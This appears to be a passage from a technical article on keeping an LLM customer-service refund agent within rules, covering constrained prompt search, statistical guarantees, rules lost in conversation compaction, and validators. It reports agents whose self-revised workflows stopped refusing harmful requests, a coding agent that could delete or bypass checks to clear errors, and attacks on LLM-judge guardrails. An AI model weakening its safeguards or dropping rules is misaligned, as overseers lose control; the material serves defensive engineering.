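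The same study also built the rule into the score by giving zero to any answer in the wrong format. The original prompt broke the format on more than 90% of items, which left almost every score at or near zero. MIPROv2, another optimizer in DSPy, returned the original prompt in all six of these runs. A search needs some way to detect that a prompt breaks the rule less often, even if it still breaks it.

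Developers can filter the worked examples that go into a prompt as well as the prompt itself, which is one use of DSPy Assertions.

### Penalties that adapt

CAPO, the Microsoft method, changes the penalties during the search. Dong and colleagues state the problem as

maximize R(p) subject to Cᵢ(p) ≤ τᵢ for every constraint i

where R(p) is the average task score of prompt p, Cᵢ(p) is its average cost on constraint i, and τᵢ is the limit. Each constraint can have its own test cases. The search ranks prompts by a Lagrangian, a standard device for turning limits into penalties:

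J(p, λ) = R(p) − Σᵢ λᵢ (Cᵢ(p) − τᵢ)

The weight λᵢ is called a multiplier. After each round, CAPO updates it according to how far the leading prompts are from the limit:

λᵢ ← λᵢ + β (Ĉᵢ − τᵢ), kept between 0 and λ_max

Here Ĉᵢ is the measured cost of the leading prompt, or the average over several, and β sets the speed of the change. A violation raises the multiplier, and slack (the unused room below a limit) lowers it. In the paper's customer-service tests, each multiplier starts at 1 and cannot exceed 10, and β is 4. One round works as follows:

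1. CAPO runs every prompt in its pool on the test cases and computes J.
2. It draws four parents at random, favouring those with a high J.
3. For each parent, a critic model summarises the failures, grouped by constraint. A second model receives this summary and the multipliers, and writes two new versions of the prompt.
4. CAPO tests the new prompts and ranks them together with the old ones.
5. It updates the multipliers from the top prompt and keeps the best six for the next round.

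The multipliers therefore affect both the ranking and the instructions to the model that rewrites the prompts. The customer-service searches ran for up to six rounds.

Consider Rule D alone, with τ at 0.10, and two invented prompts:

| Prompt | Correct decisions | Handovers | J when λ = 1 | J when λ = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.740 | 0.700 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.720 | 0.728 |

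In the first round, prompt 4 leads even though it breaks the rule. Its excess is 0.10, so λ rises to 1 + 4 × 0.10 = 1.4, which puts prompt 5 in the lead. If the search finds nothing better, prompt 5's slack then lowers λ by 0.08 a round, to 1.32, 1.24 and 1.16. At 1.16, prompt 4 narrowly leads again.

Suppose instead that a rewrite in the second round produces prompt 6, which decides 76% of cases correctly and hands over exactly 10%. Its score is 0.76 for any λ, which is higher than the other two prompts' scores at λ = 1.4. Since it has neither excess nor slack, λ stays at 1.4.

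### Weak points in the theory

Dong and colleagues prove a bound on how far the search can end up from the best trade-off. The proof replaces prompts with points in a continuous space where the score has a single smooth peak, and assumes that rewrites tend to raise the score. Real prompts are separate pieces of text, so the method can fail. Suppose three prompts decide 85%, 68% and 60% of cases correctly and hand over 20%, 9% and 2% respectively. The second is the best within the 10% limit, but no value of the multiplier λ ranks it first, because the first prompt beats it when λ is below about 1.5 and the third beats it when λ is above about 1.1. CAPO has some protection because it keeps several prompts in its pool and checks which of them are feasible.

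The bound also applies to an average of the points visited during the search, but texts can't be averaged into a prompt to deploy. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) raises a similar objection to Lagrangian methods for training models, since a large model's parameters can't be averaged either. It proposes a fixed penalty that applies only when a constraint is violated. With a weight of 2, this would pick the right prompt in the example, because the first prompt's score would fall to 65% while the second and third would keep their 68% and 60%. The developer would still have to choose a large enough weight, and the paper applies the penalty to model training, not prompt search.

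### Results in customer service

The main experiments used two models and three domains from tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service cases in which an agent talks to a customer, uses tools and follows a written policy. Before each search, Dong and colleagues set limits on requests for a human agent, tool calls beyond the number in a reference solution, and the length of the system prompt. They used the original prompt's results on the training cases as a baseline for these limits.

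The comparison covers CAPO and three other optimizers, which received the same measurements as CAPO. APO and GEPA used a fixed penalty with a weight of 1 on every constraint, while MOPO used a Pareto ranking. APO is an earlier method that rewrites prompts based on written criticism. CAPO(EA) is a variant of CAPO that chooses parents more evenly. The table gives the percentage of cases solved, with a tick where the prompt met every limit.

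| Domain and model | Original prompt | APO | GEPA | MOPO | CAPO(EA) | CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-5-mini | 25.0 ✓ | 25.0 | 30.0 ✓ | 45.0 | 50.0 ✓ | 45.0 ✓ |
| Airline, GPT-5.1 | 55.0 | 45.0 | 65.0 | 60.0 | 50.0 | 45.0 ✓ |
| Retail, GPT-5-mini | 50.0 | 57.5 | 50.0 | 55.0 | 50.0 ✓ | 55.0 ✓ |
| Retail, GPT-5.1 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 45.0 | 75.0 | 67.5 ✓ | 62.5 ✓ |
| Telecom, GPT-5-mini | 40.0 | 37.5 ✓ | 32.5 | 45.0 | 47.5 | 50.0 ✓ |
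| Telecom, GPT-5.1 | 60.0 | 55.0 | 52.5 | 67.5 | 67.5 | 75.0 ✓ |

CAPO met the limits in all six settings. The original prompt, APO and GEPA each met them in one, and MOPO in none. The paper's text says the best feasible CAPO prompt was at least as accurate as the original in every setting, but its figures show a drop from 55% to 45% for the airline with GPT-5.1. The difference is two cases out of 20, and the original prompt broke two of the limits there.

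Some failures were narrow. For example, MOPO's telecom prompt for GPT-5-mini failed only because it exceeded the 5,000-character limit by 16 characters. Without the length limit, MOPO would have been feasible in two settings, still far behind CAPO.

The adaptive penalties seem to matter. In the airline domain with GPT-5-mini, only telling the rewriting model the limits produced a prompt that used 207% more tool calls than the reference solution, when the limit was 105%. An evolutionary search with fixed weights reached 120%, and CAPO reached 104.9%. But CAPO's result depended on β, and rose above the limit to 128% when β was 0.5, 2 or 8 instead of 4.

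An impossible limit can also make the method violate a different limit. When Dong and colleagues cut the airline's allowance for extra tool calls to 50%, the multiplier on that limit rose to its cap of 10, and the final prompt still used 92%. Requests for a human agent rose to 95 per 100 conversations, up from 20 when the allowance was 100% and well over the limit of 35. Transferring a customer to a human agent evidently takes fewer tool calls than solving the problem.

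### Noise in the measurements

CAPO adjusts its penalties using costs measured over a limited number of test runs, so those costs are never exact. Dong and colleagues tested the effect of this inexactness by adding random errors to the costs that set the multipliers and decide whether a prompt is feasible. They did not change the costs used for ranking or for the final test.

With a standard deviation of 0.5, the retail prompt still met its limits on tool calls and requests for a human, but the airline and telecom prompts each broke one. Airline tool calls rose from 105% to 123% above the reference, and telecom requests for a human rose from 62.5 to 75 per 100 conversations. With a standard deviation of 2, all three prompts failed.

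These errors are large. With β at 4, an error of 0.5 moves a multiplier by 2, which is twice its starting value. The standard error on CAPO's airline tool calls was about 0.09, so ordinary sampling noise should do less damage than this test suggests. But the test covers only errors that average out. If the retailer's judge consistently misses some breaches of Rule C, the measured breach rate will always be too low, and so will the multiplier.

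### DCAPO, a trained rewriter

In CAPO, the model that rewrites the prompts doesn't learn from its successful rewrites. DCAPO, from the same paper, trains a small model to do the rewriting. The small model first learns to imitate successful CAPO rewrites. Then, during reinforcement learning, it writes several versions of the same prompt and is rewarded for those with a higher J. The agent that serves customers does not change.

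With two sizes of Qwen3 as the agent, DCAPO produced a feasible prompt in all three domains. When DCAPO could rewrite each prompt twice, the larger agent's accuracy rose from 15% to 25% on airline cases and from 25% to 30% on telecom cases, but fell from 45% to 37.5% on retail cases. Retail accuracy stayed at 45% when DCAPO could rewrite each prompt only once.

Dong and colleagues also trained the agent itself with fixed penalties. Under the stricter penalties, the larger airline agent met every limit but solved none of its 20 cases.

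Without further training, a rewriter trained on telecom cases reduced extra tool calls in retail and airline cases, but not enough to meet the limits. Extra calls fell from 84% to 67% in retail, where the limit was 60%, and from 329% to 220% for the airline, where the limit was 200%.

### How a threshold uses up slack

Under a threshold constraint, any prompt below the limit is acceptable. If the original prompt does much better than the limit requires, the search can accept a worse result on that measure in exchange for an improvement elsewhere.

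This may have happened in the paper's chatbot test, which maximized accuracy on school mathematics under four limits. The table compares the original prompt with the result of CAPO(EA):

| Measure | Limit | Original prompt | CAPO(EA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems solved | none | 93.0% | 92.2% |
| Answers over 512 characters | 15% | 78.1% | 0% |
| Harmless requests refused | 12% | 17.2% | 10.2% |
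| Harmful requests not refused | 5% | 0.8% | 3.1% |
| Errors in counting letters | 10% | 3.1% | 9.4% |

The new prompt meets every constraint. The search brought the two measures that were over their limits within them, but the two that had slack got worse. Safety violations rose from 1 to 4 in 128 test requests, which could be chance. The rise in counting errors, from 4 to 12 out of 128, is less likely to be chance.

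The update rule explains how this can happen. If the measured safety violation rate stayed at 0.8%, the multiplier would fall by about 0.17 after each round (4 × (0.05 − 0.008)), from 1 at the start to about 0.16 by the sixth round. An extra percentage point of safety violations would then lower the prompt's score less than a fifth as much as a lost percentage point of accuracy. Once the multiplier reaches zero, extra violations don't lower the score at all until the leading prompt exceeds the limit.

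The search doesn't always use the slack the constraints allow. The standard version of CAPO ended with no safety violations on the same test and refused only 7.8% of harmless requests, though it solved 89.8% of the mathematics problems. Its prompt includes an instruction to turn borderline requests into harmless or illustrative scenarios instead of refusing them. This helps keep refusals within the limit, but its effect on safety depends on how well the model judges what is harmless.

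Prompt length shows the same tendency. The original airline prompt had 306 characters, and CAPO's prompt for GPT-5-mini had 4,984, just under the limit of 5,000. A longer prompt harms nobody, but a retailer that would be unhappy with a 5% rate of privacy breaches should not set the limit at 5%. If the current prompt breaks Rule C in 0.5% of messages and the retailer wants that rate to get no worse, it should set the limit at 0.5% and use enough test messages to measure a rate that low.

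### Averages and whole conversations

Optimizer-time constraints suit rules about averages, such as Rule D or a limit on how often the agent refuses harmless requests. A developer can measure refusals on harmless requests alone and safety on harmful ones. Making the agent safer tends to make it refuse more harmless requests, so the search looks for a prompt that meets both requirements.

Constraints can also cover everything an agent does during a task. In a software repair test, Dong and colleagues limited the size of the change, the number of files touched and the number of steps. The agent repaired the same 5 of 30 problems with the original prompt, MOPO's prompt and CAPO's prompt, but only CAPO's prompt met every limit. The agent averaged about 19 steps with CAPO's prompt, compared with 21 with the original. A better prompt can lead an agent to finish sooner, whereas a runtime check that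 stops it at the twentieth step may leave the repair unfinished.

The refund agent could still hand over half of the customers who write in Spanish while keeping handovers at 10% overall. Since each constraint can have its own test cases, the retailer could add a separate limit for those customers. It could also limit the share of ineligible requests that the agent pays, so that the search does not satisfy Rule D by approving requests that should have gone to a person.

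Developers can add such rules after a search has begun. In one chatbot run, Dong and colleagues added a limit on answer length after six rounds, starting its multiplier at zero and keeping the existing prompts and other multipliers. The new multiplier rose until overlong answers disappeared, and accuracy recovered over the same period. More rules make the search harder. In an airline test with nine constraints, the limits on slow replies and number of turns were easy to meet, but violations of the limits on tool use and wordiness persisted.

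Rule B, which caps each refund at what the customer paid, fits this method poorly. The retailer could include the rule as a cost with a limit of zero, and the agent might never overpay in testing with the resulting prompt, but nothing would stop it from overpaying the next customer. Dong and colleagues say that prompt optimization does not replace hard safeguards for irreversible or high-stakes actions, and a payment can be both irreversible and high-stakes.

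## How far a tuned prompt's compliance extends

Dong and colleagues do not claim a finite-sample guarantee for a prompt that meets every limit in testing. Their final tests used only 20 airline, 40 retail and 40 telecom cases. With GPT-5-mini, CAPO's airline prompt met the limit on extra tool calls by only 0.1 percentage points, with a standard error of about 9 points, so it could easily have exceeded the limit in a second test on 20 new cases.

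### What a clean test proves

Suppose a prompt breaks a rule in a share v of cases. The chance that n independent cases all comply is (1 − v)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for v gives a 95% upper limit on the violation rate after a test with no violations:

v = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A prompt with a violation rate above 13.9% would have less than a 5% chance of producing no violations in 20 test cases. The limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 1 − 0.861.

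| Cases tested, all compliant | 95% upper limit on the violation rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 128 | 2.3% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 2,000 | 0.15% |
| 29,956 | 0.01% |

For large tests the limit is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The last row comes from solving 0.9999ⁿ = 0.05 for n. To show that the refund agent breaks Rule C in fewer than 1 in 10,000 messages, the retailer would need about 30,000 test messages without a breach, and somebody would have to check them all. *SGM* (2025), a paper on agents that modify themselves, gives an upper limit of 0.192% for 2,000 trials with no errors, slightly above the figure in the table because it uses a more conservative formula.

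If the test does contain violations, the upper limit is the Clopper–Pearson bound, the violation rate at which a result this good or better would occur 5% of the time. In the chatbot test by Dong and colleagues, both versions of CAPO produced a prompt that met the 5% limit on safety violations. One prompt had no violations in 128 requests, which gives an upper limit of 2.3%. The other had four, or 3.1%, which gives an upper limit of 7.0%. Only the first result shows with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 5%.

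A developer therefore needs a prompt that does noticeably better in the test than the rule requires. A test of 300 cases shows with 95% confidence that the refund agent stays within Rule D's 10% limit only if the agent hands over at most 21 of them, or 7%.

The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent and that every violation is detected. Ten messages from one conversation give the retailer less evidence than ten from different conversations, because an agent that confuses two customers may keep confusing them. If the judge labeling the test messages misses half of all privacy breaches, an upper limit of 1.0% on flagged messages becomes an upper limit of 2.0% on actual breaches.

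### Choosing among many prompts

A search tests many prompts and keeps the best, which makes a lucky result more likely. Suppose 100 prompts each break Rule C in 1.5% of messages. A given prompt has only a 1.1% chance of producing 300 messages without a breach (0.985³⁰⁰). But the chance that at least one of the 100 does so is about 66%, if their results are independent. The search would choose that prompt, and the table would wrongly list its violation rate as below 1.0%.

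Repeated search tends to favour changes whose scores are inflated by noise. *SAGE*, a 2026 paper on self-improving agents (unrelated to the system that translates mathematics into Lean), calls this the optimizer's curse.

The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the permitted chance of error among the prompts. With 100 prompts, each gets 0.05% instead of 5%, and the upper limit after 300 clean messages becomes

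1 − 0.0005^(1/300) ≈ 2.5%

A prompt with a violation rate of 2.5% has a 0.05% chance of handling 300 test messages without a violation. The chance that at least one of 100 such prompts does so is at most 100 × 0.05% = 5%, even if their results are not independent. To lower the limit from 2.5% back to 1.0%, the retailer would need 757 clean messages instead of the 299 needed for a single prompt. The limit rises slowly as the number of prompts grows, and with 10,000 prompts it would be 4.0% after 300 clean messages.

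The list of prompts has to be complete before the test begins. GEPA and CAPO generate new prompts based on how earlier ones performed, so counting the prompts they generated does not account for all those they could have generated.

A fresh test set avoids this difficulty. The developer finishes the search, freezes the chosen prompt and tests it once on cases the search did not use. After 300 clean messages, the upper limit is 1.0%, however many prompts the search tried. Dong and colleagues kept their final test cases separate from the search. But if the prompt fails and the developer revises it in response, those cases are no longer fresh.

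### Procedures with a statistical guarantee

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, give a general procedure for a fixed list of candidates. The developer sets a limit on the risk, such as a 2% violation rate, and a permitted chance of error, δ. The procedure then works as follows:

1. For each candidate, start from the assumption that its risk is over the limit.
2. Calculate a p-value, which bounds the chance that a candidate over the limit would do this well on the test cases.
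3. Certify the candidate if its p-value is low enough. With a Bonferroni correction for N candidates, the cut-off is δ/N.
4. Deploy any certified candidate, or none if the list is empty.

The guarantee covers all the certified candidates at once, so the developer can reuse the same cases to pick the most accurate of them.

Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe fixed-sequence testing, which needs no correction. The retailer could use results from the search to rank its prompts from most to least cautious. It would then test them in that order on new cases, allowing each test the full 5% chance of error, and stop at the first failure. An unsafe prompt can be certified only if the first unsafe prompt in the sequence passes, which happens at most 5% of the time.

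Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2023) apply this approach to prompts in *Prompt Risk Control* and extend it beyond averages, because a prompt with low average toxicity may still produce a few very toxic replies. In one experiment they required, with 95% confidence, that at least 92.5% of a chatbot's replies score no more than 0.05 for toxicity. They tested 20 prompts on 3,500 user queries. The prompt with the highest helpfulness score broke the requirement on new cases, while the most helpful certified prompt met it. The method can also limit differences between groups, such as a gap in error rates between customers writing in English and those writing in Spanish.

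Another approach builds the final test into the training procedure. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, divide the data into two parts. They use one part to train a model under a stricter version of the safety limit, so that it is more likely to pass the test, and the other to calculate an upper bound on the model's average harm. If that bound is too high, the procedure returns "No Solution Found" and the developer can go back to the original model.

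They train model weights, but a developer could use the same two stages for prompts. Their guarantee concerns the harm score from another trained model, so it would miss any harm that model doesn't recognise. Their main version also relies on an approximation that works best with large samples.

### Searching while protecting the test cases

A search that reports "no solution" may have ended just before finding a good prompt. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) proposes two ways to combine prompt search with a guarantee. Both tune the instructions of a language model that decides whether to block text, to let through as much harmless text as possible while keeping the miss rate within a limit, with 90% confidence.

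The simpler method, CPS, uses GEPA to write 20 prompts from training data. It then tests the prompts on separate cases, using Learn then Test with a Bonferroni correction. If none of the 20 qualifies, CPS returns nothing.

The other method, CRISP, keeps writing prompts in response to the test, but limits what the search can learn from the protected cases:

1. It calculates an upper limit on the miss rate from the training cases. If this is too high, it rejects the prompt without using the protected cases.
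2. Otherwise it calculates the same limit from the protected cases. If the training figure is higher, the search receives only that figure.
3. If the protected cases give a figure at least as high, the search receives a rounded estimate and uses up part of a fixed error budget. The search stops when it can no longer give a valid answer within that budget.

Jawad and colleagues tested both methods on attempts to get malicious instructions past the judge, using two datasets, two judge models and limits of 10%, 20% and 30%. CPS found a certifiable prompt in 8 of the 12 settings and CRISP in all 12. Every certified prompt stayed within its limit on the final test cases. They then repeated the CRISP experiment on 50 random splits of one dataset. With a 20% limit, CRISP returned a prompt on 49 splits, and all 49 prompts met the limit. With a 30% limit, it returned a prompt on all 50 splits, and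 all 50 met the limit.

A stricter guarantee can block more harmless text and require more attacks for certification. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, CRISP's prompt let through 86% of harmless text under a 30% limit but only 58% under a 10% limit. The smaller dataset had 149 attacks for certification. With 20 candidate prompts, CPS could certify a miss rate below 10% only for a prompt that missed at most five of those attacks, or 3.4%. Certifying a miss rate below 1% with the same confidence and number of prompts would require at least 528 attacks without a miss.

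### When customers or models change

All of these procedures assume that the test cases are random draws from the same population as deployment cases. Suppose the refund agent breaks Rule C in 0.5% of ordinary messages but in 20% of messages about parcels left with a neighbour, because the order notes contain the neighbour's details. If 1% of the test cases involve a neighbour, the overall violation rate is 0.7%. If a new courier raises that share to 15% in deployment, the rate there becomes 3.4% with the same prompt.

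Dong and colleagues tested CAPO under a milder change. They grouped airline cases by similarity and tuned a prompt on the group least like the test cases. Requests for a human agent rose to 25 per 100 conversations, from 5 with the usual set-up. The prompt still met all three limits, including the limit of 35 on these requests, but it would have failed a limit like Rule D's. There were only 20 test cases, so some of the increase may be due to chance.

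A developer who knows how the inputs have changed can sometimes correct for the change. Zollo and colleagues use scored old cases and unscored new ones. A classifier estimates how common each kind of old case is in the new traffic, and the method resamples the old cases to match. It then raises the upper limit to allow for errors in those estimates. The correction works only if the same input would lead to the same range of results in both settings.

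The correction was tested on a shift from ordinary chatbot queries to deliberately harmful ones. The uncorrected upper limit on median toxicity was 0.00078, which failed because the actual median was 0.00083. The corrected limit of 0.01541 held, but it was about 19 times the actual median.

Hostile customers are harder to allow for because they can keep trying and adapt their messages to the agent's replies. Jawad and colleagues tested repeated attacks separately, using 30 attacks with up to 100 variations of each. At least one variation got past GEPA's prompt for 80% of the attacks, compared with 7% or less for CRISP's strictest prompt. This is encouraging, but their guarantee does not cover repeated attacks. The sample is also small, and 7% of it is two successes, which would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 20%.

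A new model version also cancels the guarantee, because the test applied to one prompt paired with one model. In the same study, GPT-4o mini missed 60% of attacks in one dataset when it judged them with the untuned prompt, and GPT-5.4 mini missed 38%. The newer model did better there, but the retailer would need another test to know whether it also does better with the retailer's own prompt. Zollo and colleagues accept models available only over the internet, as long as the provider does not change them without the developer's knowledge. Dong and colleagues used dated versions of OpenAI's models, and a retailer could do the same until OpenAI withdraws them.

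### Edits after the test

A guarantee applies only to the exact prompt that passed the test. If the retailer extends the return period before Christmas and somebody changes one sentence of the prompt to match, the new prompt is untested, though the change may be harmless.

Agents that edit their own instructions create this problem repeatedly. *PACE* (2026) compares rules for deciding when such an agent should keep an edit. Agents that kept every edit that raised the score accepted an average of 13 to 21 edits per run, and a later check found that 72% to 100% of these were not real improvements. With statistical tests, agents accepted fewer than one edit per run. The harm varied among the small models used. The smallest lost 4.9 percentage points of accuracy, while the largest had no net loss.

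If each edit carries a separate 5% risk of being wrongly accepted, the chance of wrongly accepting at least one over 20 edits could reach 64%. According to *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026), *PACE* limits false acceptances within a single round, while the method in *SGM* limits them across all rounds.

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) spreads a fixed error budget over an unlimited series of edits by giving later edits smaller shares. For example, the retailer could allow a 2.5% chance of error for the first edit, 1.25% for the second and half the previous share for each later edit, so the total never exceeds 5%. The tenth edit would then need 988 clean messages to show a violation rate below 1%, compared with 299 for a single test at the usual 5%.

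According to the same paper, it is still unclear whether such guarantees hold in practice, because an edit can change the cases the agent later receives. For instance, if the refund agent starts to approve claims more readily, it may attract more dishonest ones. These tests measure whether an edit improves the agent's performance. The retailer would need a separate test for Rule C, since an edit can improve refund decisions while weakening privacy.

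### Rules that disappear in a rewrite

An optimizer may drop a rule that its score doesn't measure. In an experiment in *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), software revised an agent's workflow 20 times to improve its results on programming tasks, and the agent's refusal rate on a set of harmful programming requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The final workflow didn't look dangerous, so a reviewer could easily have approved it.

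The filter in *Mi-Memory*, which rejects a rewritten prompt if a required clause is missing, would not catch a change like this. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026), which studies agents that save procedures for later use, uses a language model to compare each revised procedure with the previous version. The model checks, among other things, whether a verification step was dropped. For the refund agent, this might catch a rewrite that changed "check the payment method, then issue the refund" to "issue the refund". The check is itself a learned validator, so it can miss things.

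*Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?* (2025) warns that small corruptions in the feedback can carry over from one rewrite to the next.

Rules can also disappear without any prompt optimization. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so software that runs long tasks periodically replaces the conversation so far with a summary, a process called compaction. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested seven models on tasks where an early instruction forbade an action that a later request called for. The models never broke the rule while the full conversation was available, but they broke it in 30% of cases after one compaction.

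To confirm the cause, Chen edited the summaries given to one of the models, GLM-5.1. The model broke the rule 60% of the time when the summary omitted that rule and never when Chen put it back. A long conversation without compaction caused no violations.

Violations rose by 50 percentage points for company-specific rules, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 points for general safety rules, such as a ban on revealing a customer's social security number. Models often follow general safety rules without being told, but they cannot guess company-specific rules such as a particular retailer's refund policy.

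The rule's location also mattered. In a smaller test with three models, compaction caused no extra violations when the rule was in a system message that the software preserved. Violations rose by 50 points when the rule was in a user's instruction and by 45 points when it was in the agent's memory. The refund agent's tuned system prompt should therefore survive compaction if the software keeps it intact, but a policy that the agent looks up during the conversation may not. Chen's remedy is to copy the rules back in full after every compaction, which took about 47 tokens and brought violations back to zero.

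Chen used short summaries and tasks built to expose the problem, but Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, found similar losses with leading models on long programming tasks. The agents had to reproduce a program under three rules: no copying, no internet access and no reuse of the original. On average, the first summary left out about one of the three rules, and by the tenth compaction about two were missing. In summaries of real programming sessions, instructions about how to work or what to avoid disappeared about six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

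These figures count only the rules that the summaries left out, which the agents did not necessarily break. But performance tests probably wouldn't reveal the omissions. For the two models with the largest context windows, compacting more often made no measurable difference to task scores. An agent can reread its files to check its progress, but a rule that appeared only in the conversation is lost if the summary omits it.

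### Rules outside the prompt

Token masks and output validators keep working when the agent's instructions change, when the model is replaced, or when a customer is hostile. If an optimizer deletes every mention of JSON from the refund agent's prompt, a mask for Rule A still produces the four fields. If a summary drops the sentence about refund limits, an exact check against the order database still blocks a $400 refund on a $40 order.

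The contents of a valid reply can still get worse. Without the sentence about refund limits, the agent may propose more excessive refunds, and the validator will reject more replies. A learned validator will also miss more violations. Suppose an edit raises the violation rate for Rule C from 1% to 10%, and the validator misses 5% of violations both before and after. The share of first drafts that violate the rule but pass the check then rises from 0.05% to 0.5%. If the validator is a language model with its own prompt, a new model version or an edit to that prompt can also change its miss rate.

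The separation also depends on who can change the mask or the validator. A coding agent with write access to the retailer's repository could remove a field from the schema, raise the refund ceiling or switch a validator from blocking to logging. It could do this without intending harm, because deleting a check is an easy way to get rid of an error message. The retailer should store the schema, the validators and their settings where the agent can't edit them. The payment service should also refuse any refund request that has not passed the validator. Otherwise, an agent with access to the payment tool could bypass the validator without changing it.

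## The same rule enforced at run time, during prompt search, and both

A retailer can tune the refund agent's prompt so that the agent breaks fewer rules, and still run a validator on every reply. DSPy Assertions, an addition to the DSPy framework, let developers write a rule once and use it for both. The DSPy Assertions paper tests each use separately and then together on the same rules and tasks, so the results can be compared directly.

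### Assert and Suggest

Singhvi, Shetty and colleagues (2023), in *DSPy Assertions*, describe two commands, Assert and Suggest. Each takes a condition that is either true or false and a message for the model. In a program for the refund agent, they might look like this:

```
reply = self.decide(request=request, order=order)
dspy.Assert(reply.amount <= order.paid,
            "The refund exceeds what the customer paid.")
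dspy.Suggest(len(reply.message.split()) < 40,
             "Keep the message under 40 words.")
```

If the condition is true, the program continues. If it is false, the program returns to the step that produced the reply and calls the model again, with the failed reply and the message added to the prompt. This is called a reask. DSPy's old documentation gives a default limit of two reasks, so the model has three attempts.

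The two commands differ only when the last attempt fails. Assert fails closed by stopping the program with an error, while Suggest fails open by logging a warning and passing the reply to the next step. The condition can be any Python expression, including a call to another model. An Assert can therefore guarantee Rule B, but for Rule C it would be as fallible as the judge it calls.

### Assertions in the search

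The optimizer in this experiment searches for worked examples to put in the prompt, without rewriting the instructions. It runs the program on training tasks and keeps the runs whose final answers score well. But a run can reach the right answer despite a mistake along the way. For example, the refund agent might look up the wrong order and still correctly refuse the refund. The optimizer would keep that run, and the wrong lookup would become an example for the model to copy.

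With assertions on during the search, the program retries any step that breaks a rule, so the search collects runs with better intermediate steps. Singhvi and colleagues call this method "example bootstrapping" and state that every example it collects is guaranteed to follow the rules. By their definitions, the guarantee holds only for Assert, because a run that keeps failing a Suggest continues, and the optimizer can still keep it if its final answer scores well enough.

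Counterexample bootstrapping also keeps failed attempts. An example in the prompt then contains a failed attempt, a message explaining the error, and the corrected version. The finished program can run with these examples and no checks, which avoids retries.

### Five versions of four programs

Singhvi and colleagues built four tasks from HotPotQA, a dataset of multi-document questions. In the first, the program writes two search queries and then answers the question. In the others, it writes a long answer with citations, a multiple-choice quiz in JSON, or a tweet. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo throughout, with 300 questions for training, 300 for development and 500 for the final test.

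Each program had five versions. One used neither assertions nor a prompt search, and another used run-time assertions but no search. A third used a search without assertions, a fourth used assertions only in the search, and the last used them both in the search and at run time. For quizzes and tweets, the prompts in all five versions stated the rules, so the versions with assertions had no advantage in knowing them. The table gives test results as percentages or scores out of 100.

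| Measure | Neither | Run-time checks | Ordinary search | Assertions in search | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search queries: rules followed | 66.2 | 88.0 | 63.4 | 71.6 | 91.6 |
| Search queries: right final answer | 41.6 | 43.0 | 40.4 | 46.2 | 45.4 |
| Long answers: faithful citations | 78.8 | 90.8 | 79.6 | 81.2 | 91.8 |
| Quizzes: correct JSON | 37.6 | 98.8 | 100 | 99.8 | 100 |
| Quizzes: validity score | 30.5 | 70.5 | 81.7 | 80.5 | 87.2 |
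| Tweets: no hashtags | 19.8 | 67.6 | 100 | 95.0 | 96.2 |
| Tweets: engaging | 32.2 | 36.4 | 2.0 | 73.0 | 85.0 |
| Tweets: quality score | 30.5 | 30.6 | 32.8 | 42.9 | 45.0 |

On quizzes, ordinary prompt search did better than run-time checks, and using both did best. Adding assertions to the search made no detectable difference, since the 1.2-point gap is well within the noise for 500 items.

The validity score gives partial credit, so it differs from the share of quizzes that are valid. A quiz scores zero unless it is in JSON and includes the right answer. If it passes both tests, it gets two thirds of a point, plus the last third if a model judges the wrong options plausible. The averages imply that about 60% of quizzes passed all three tests with either run-time checks alone or ordinary search. With both, 72% passed. So most of the search's apparent lead over run-time checks comes from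 quizzes that earned partial credit.

Run-time checks did better than either kind of prompt search on the rules about search queries and citations. One of those rules required each query to differ from the earlier ones. A few examples in the prompt were enough to teach JSON formatting but not this rule, possibly because JSON looks much the same every time, while whether a query differs from earlier ones depends on the question.

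Singhvi and colleagues repeated the quiz and tweet tests with prompts that named the task but left out the rules. The quiz score was 2.3 with neither method, 68.0 with run-time checks, 80.1 with ordinary search and 81.1 with both. Combining the methods gained one point over ordinary search alone, compared with 5.5 points when the prompt stated the rules.

All of these versions used Suggest, which lets the program continue when an output still fails a check after the last retry. Of the 500 quizzes produced with run-time checks alone, the program released about six with broken JSON. Assert would have stopped the program with an error in those cases, so a developer who needs a guarantee would use Assert. The figures therefore measure how well GPT-3.5 Turbo, now a very old model, corrected its mistakes when told about them.

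### When rules conflict

The tweet program had five rules: no hashtags, at most 280 characters, the correct answer, an engaging style and faithfulness to the source. After ordinary prompt search, none of the tweets had hashtags, but the share the model judged engaging fell from 32% to 2%. With assertions in the search, 95% had no hashtags and the model judged 73% engaging.

That result clearly favored assertions, but it reversed with the shorter prompts. With ordinary search, 0.2% of tweets had no hashtags and 46.6% were engaging, while with assertions the figures were 97.4% and 2.6%. The search seems to settle on a style of tweet depending on which examples it happens to pick, and assertions do not seem to prevent this reliably.

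Singhvi and colleagues illustrate the conflict with two tweets that both correctly name the Treaty of Trianon. One has no hashtag but fails the engagement test. The other, which includes the phrase "gripping tale", passes but ends in a hashtag.

A retry that fixes one failure can also cause another. Run-time checks raised the share of tweets without hashtags from 20% to 68%, but the share with the correct answer fell from 46% to 41%, and overall quality did not change. Correctness fell even though the check compared each tweet with the reference answer, which a deployed program would not have. The printed code also passes "N/A" to the faithfulness judge instead of the source passages, so if the experiment used that code, the judge had nothing to compare the tweet with.

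In the refund agent, a developer could use Assert for rules that must hold, such as the cap on refunds, and Suggest for preferences such as length. Then a long message would not stop a valid refund. If two Assert rules conflict, the program will stop on many ordinary requests, which is at least easy to notice.

### BestOfN and Refine

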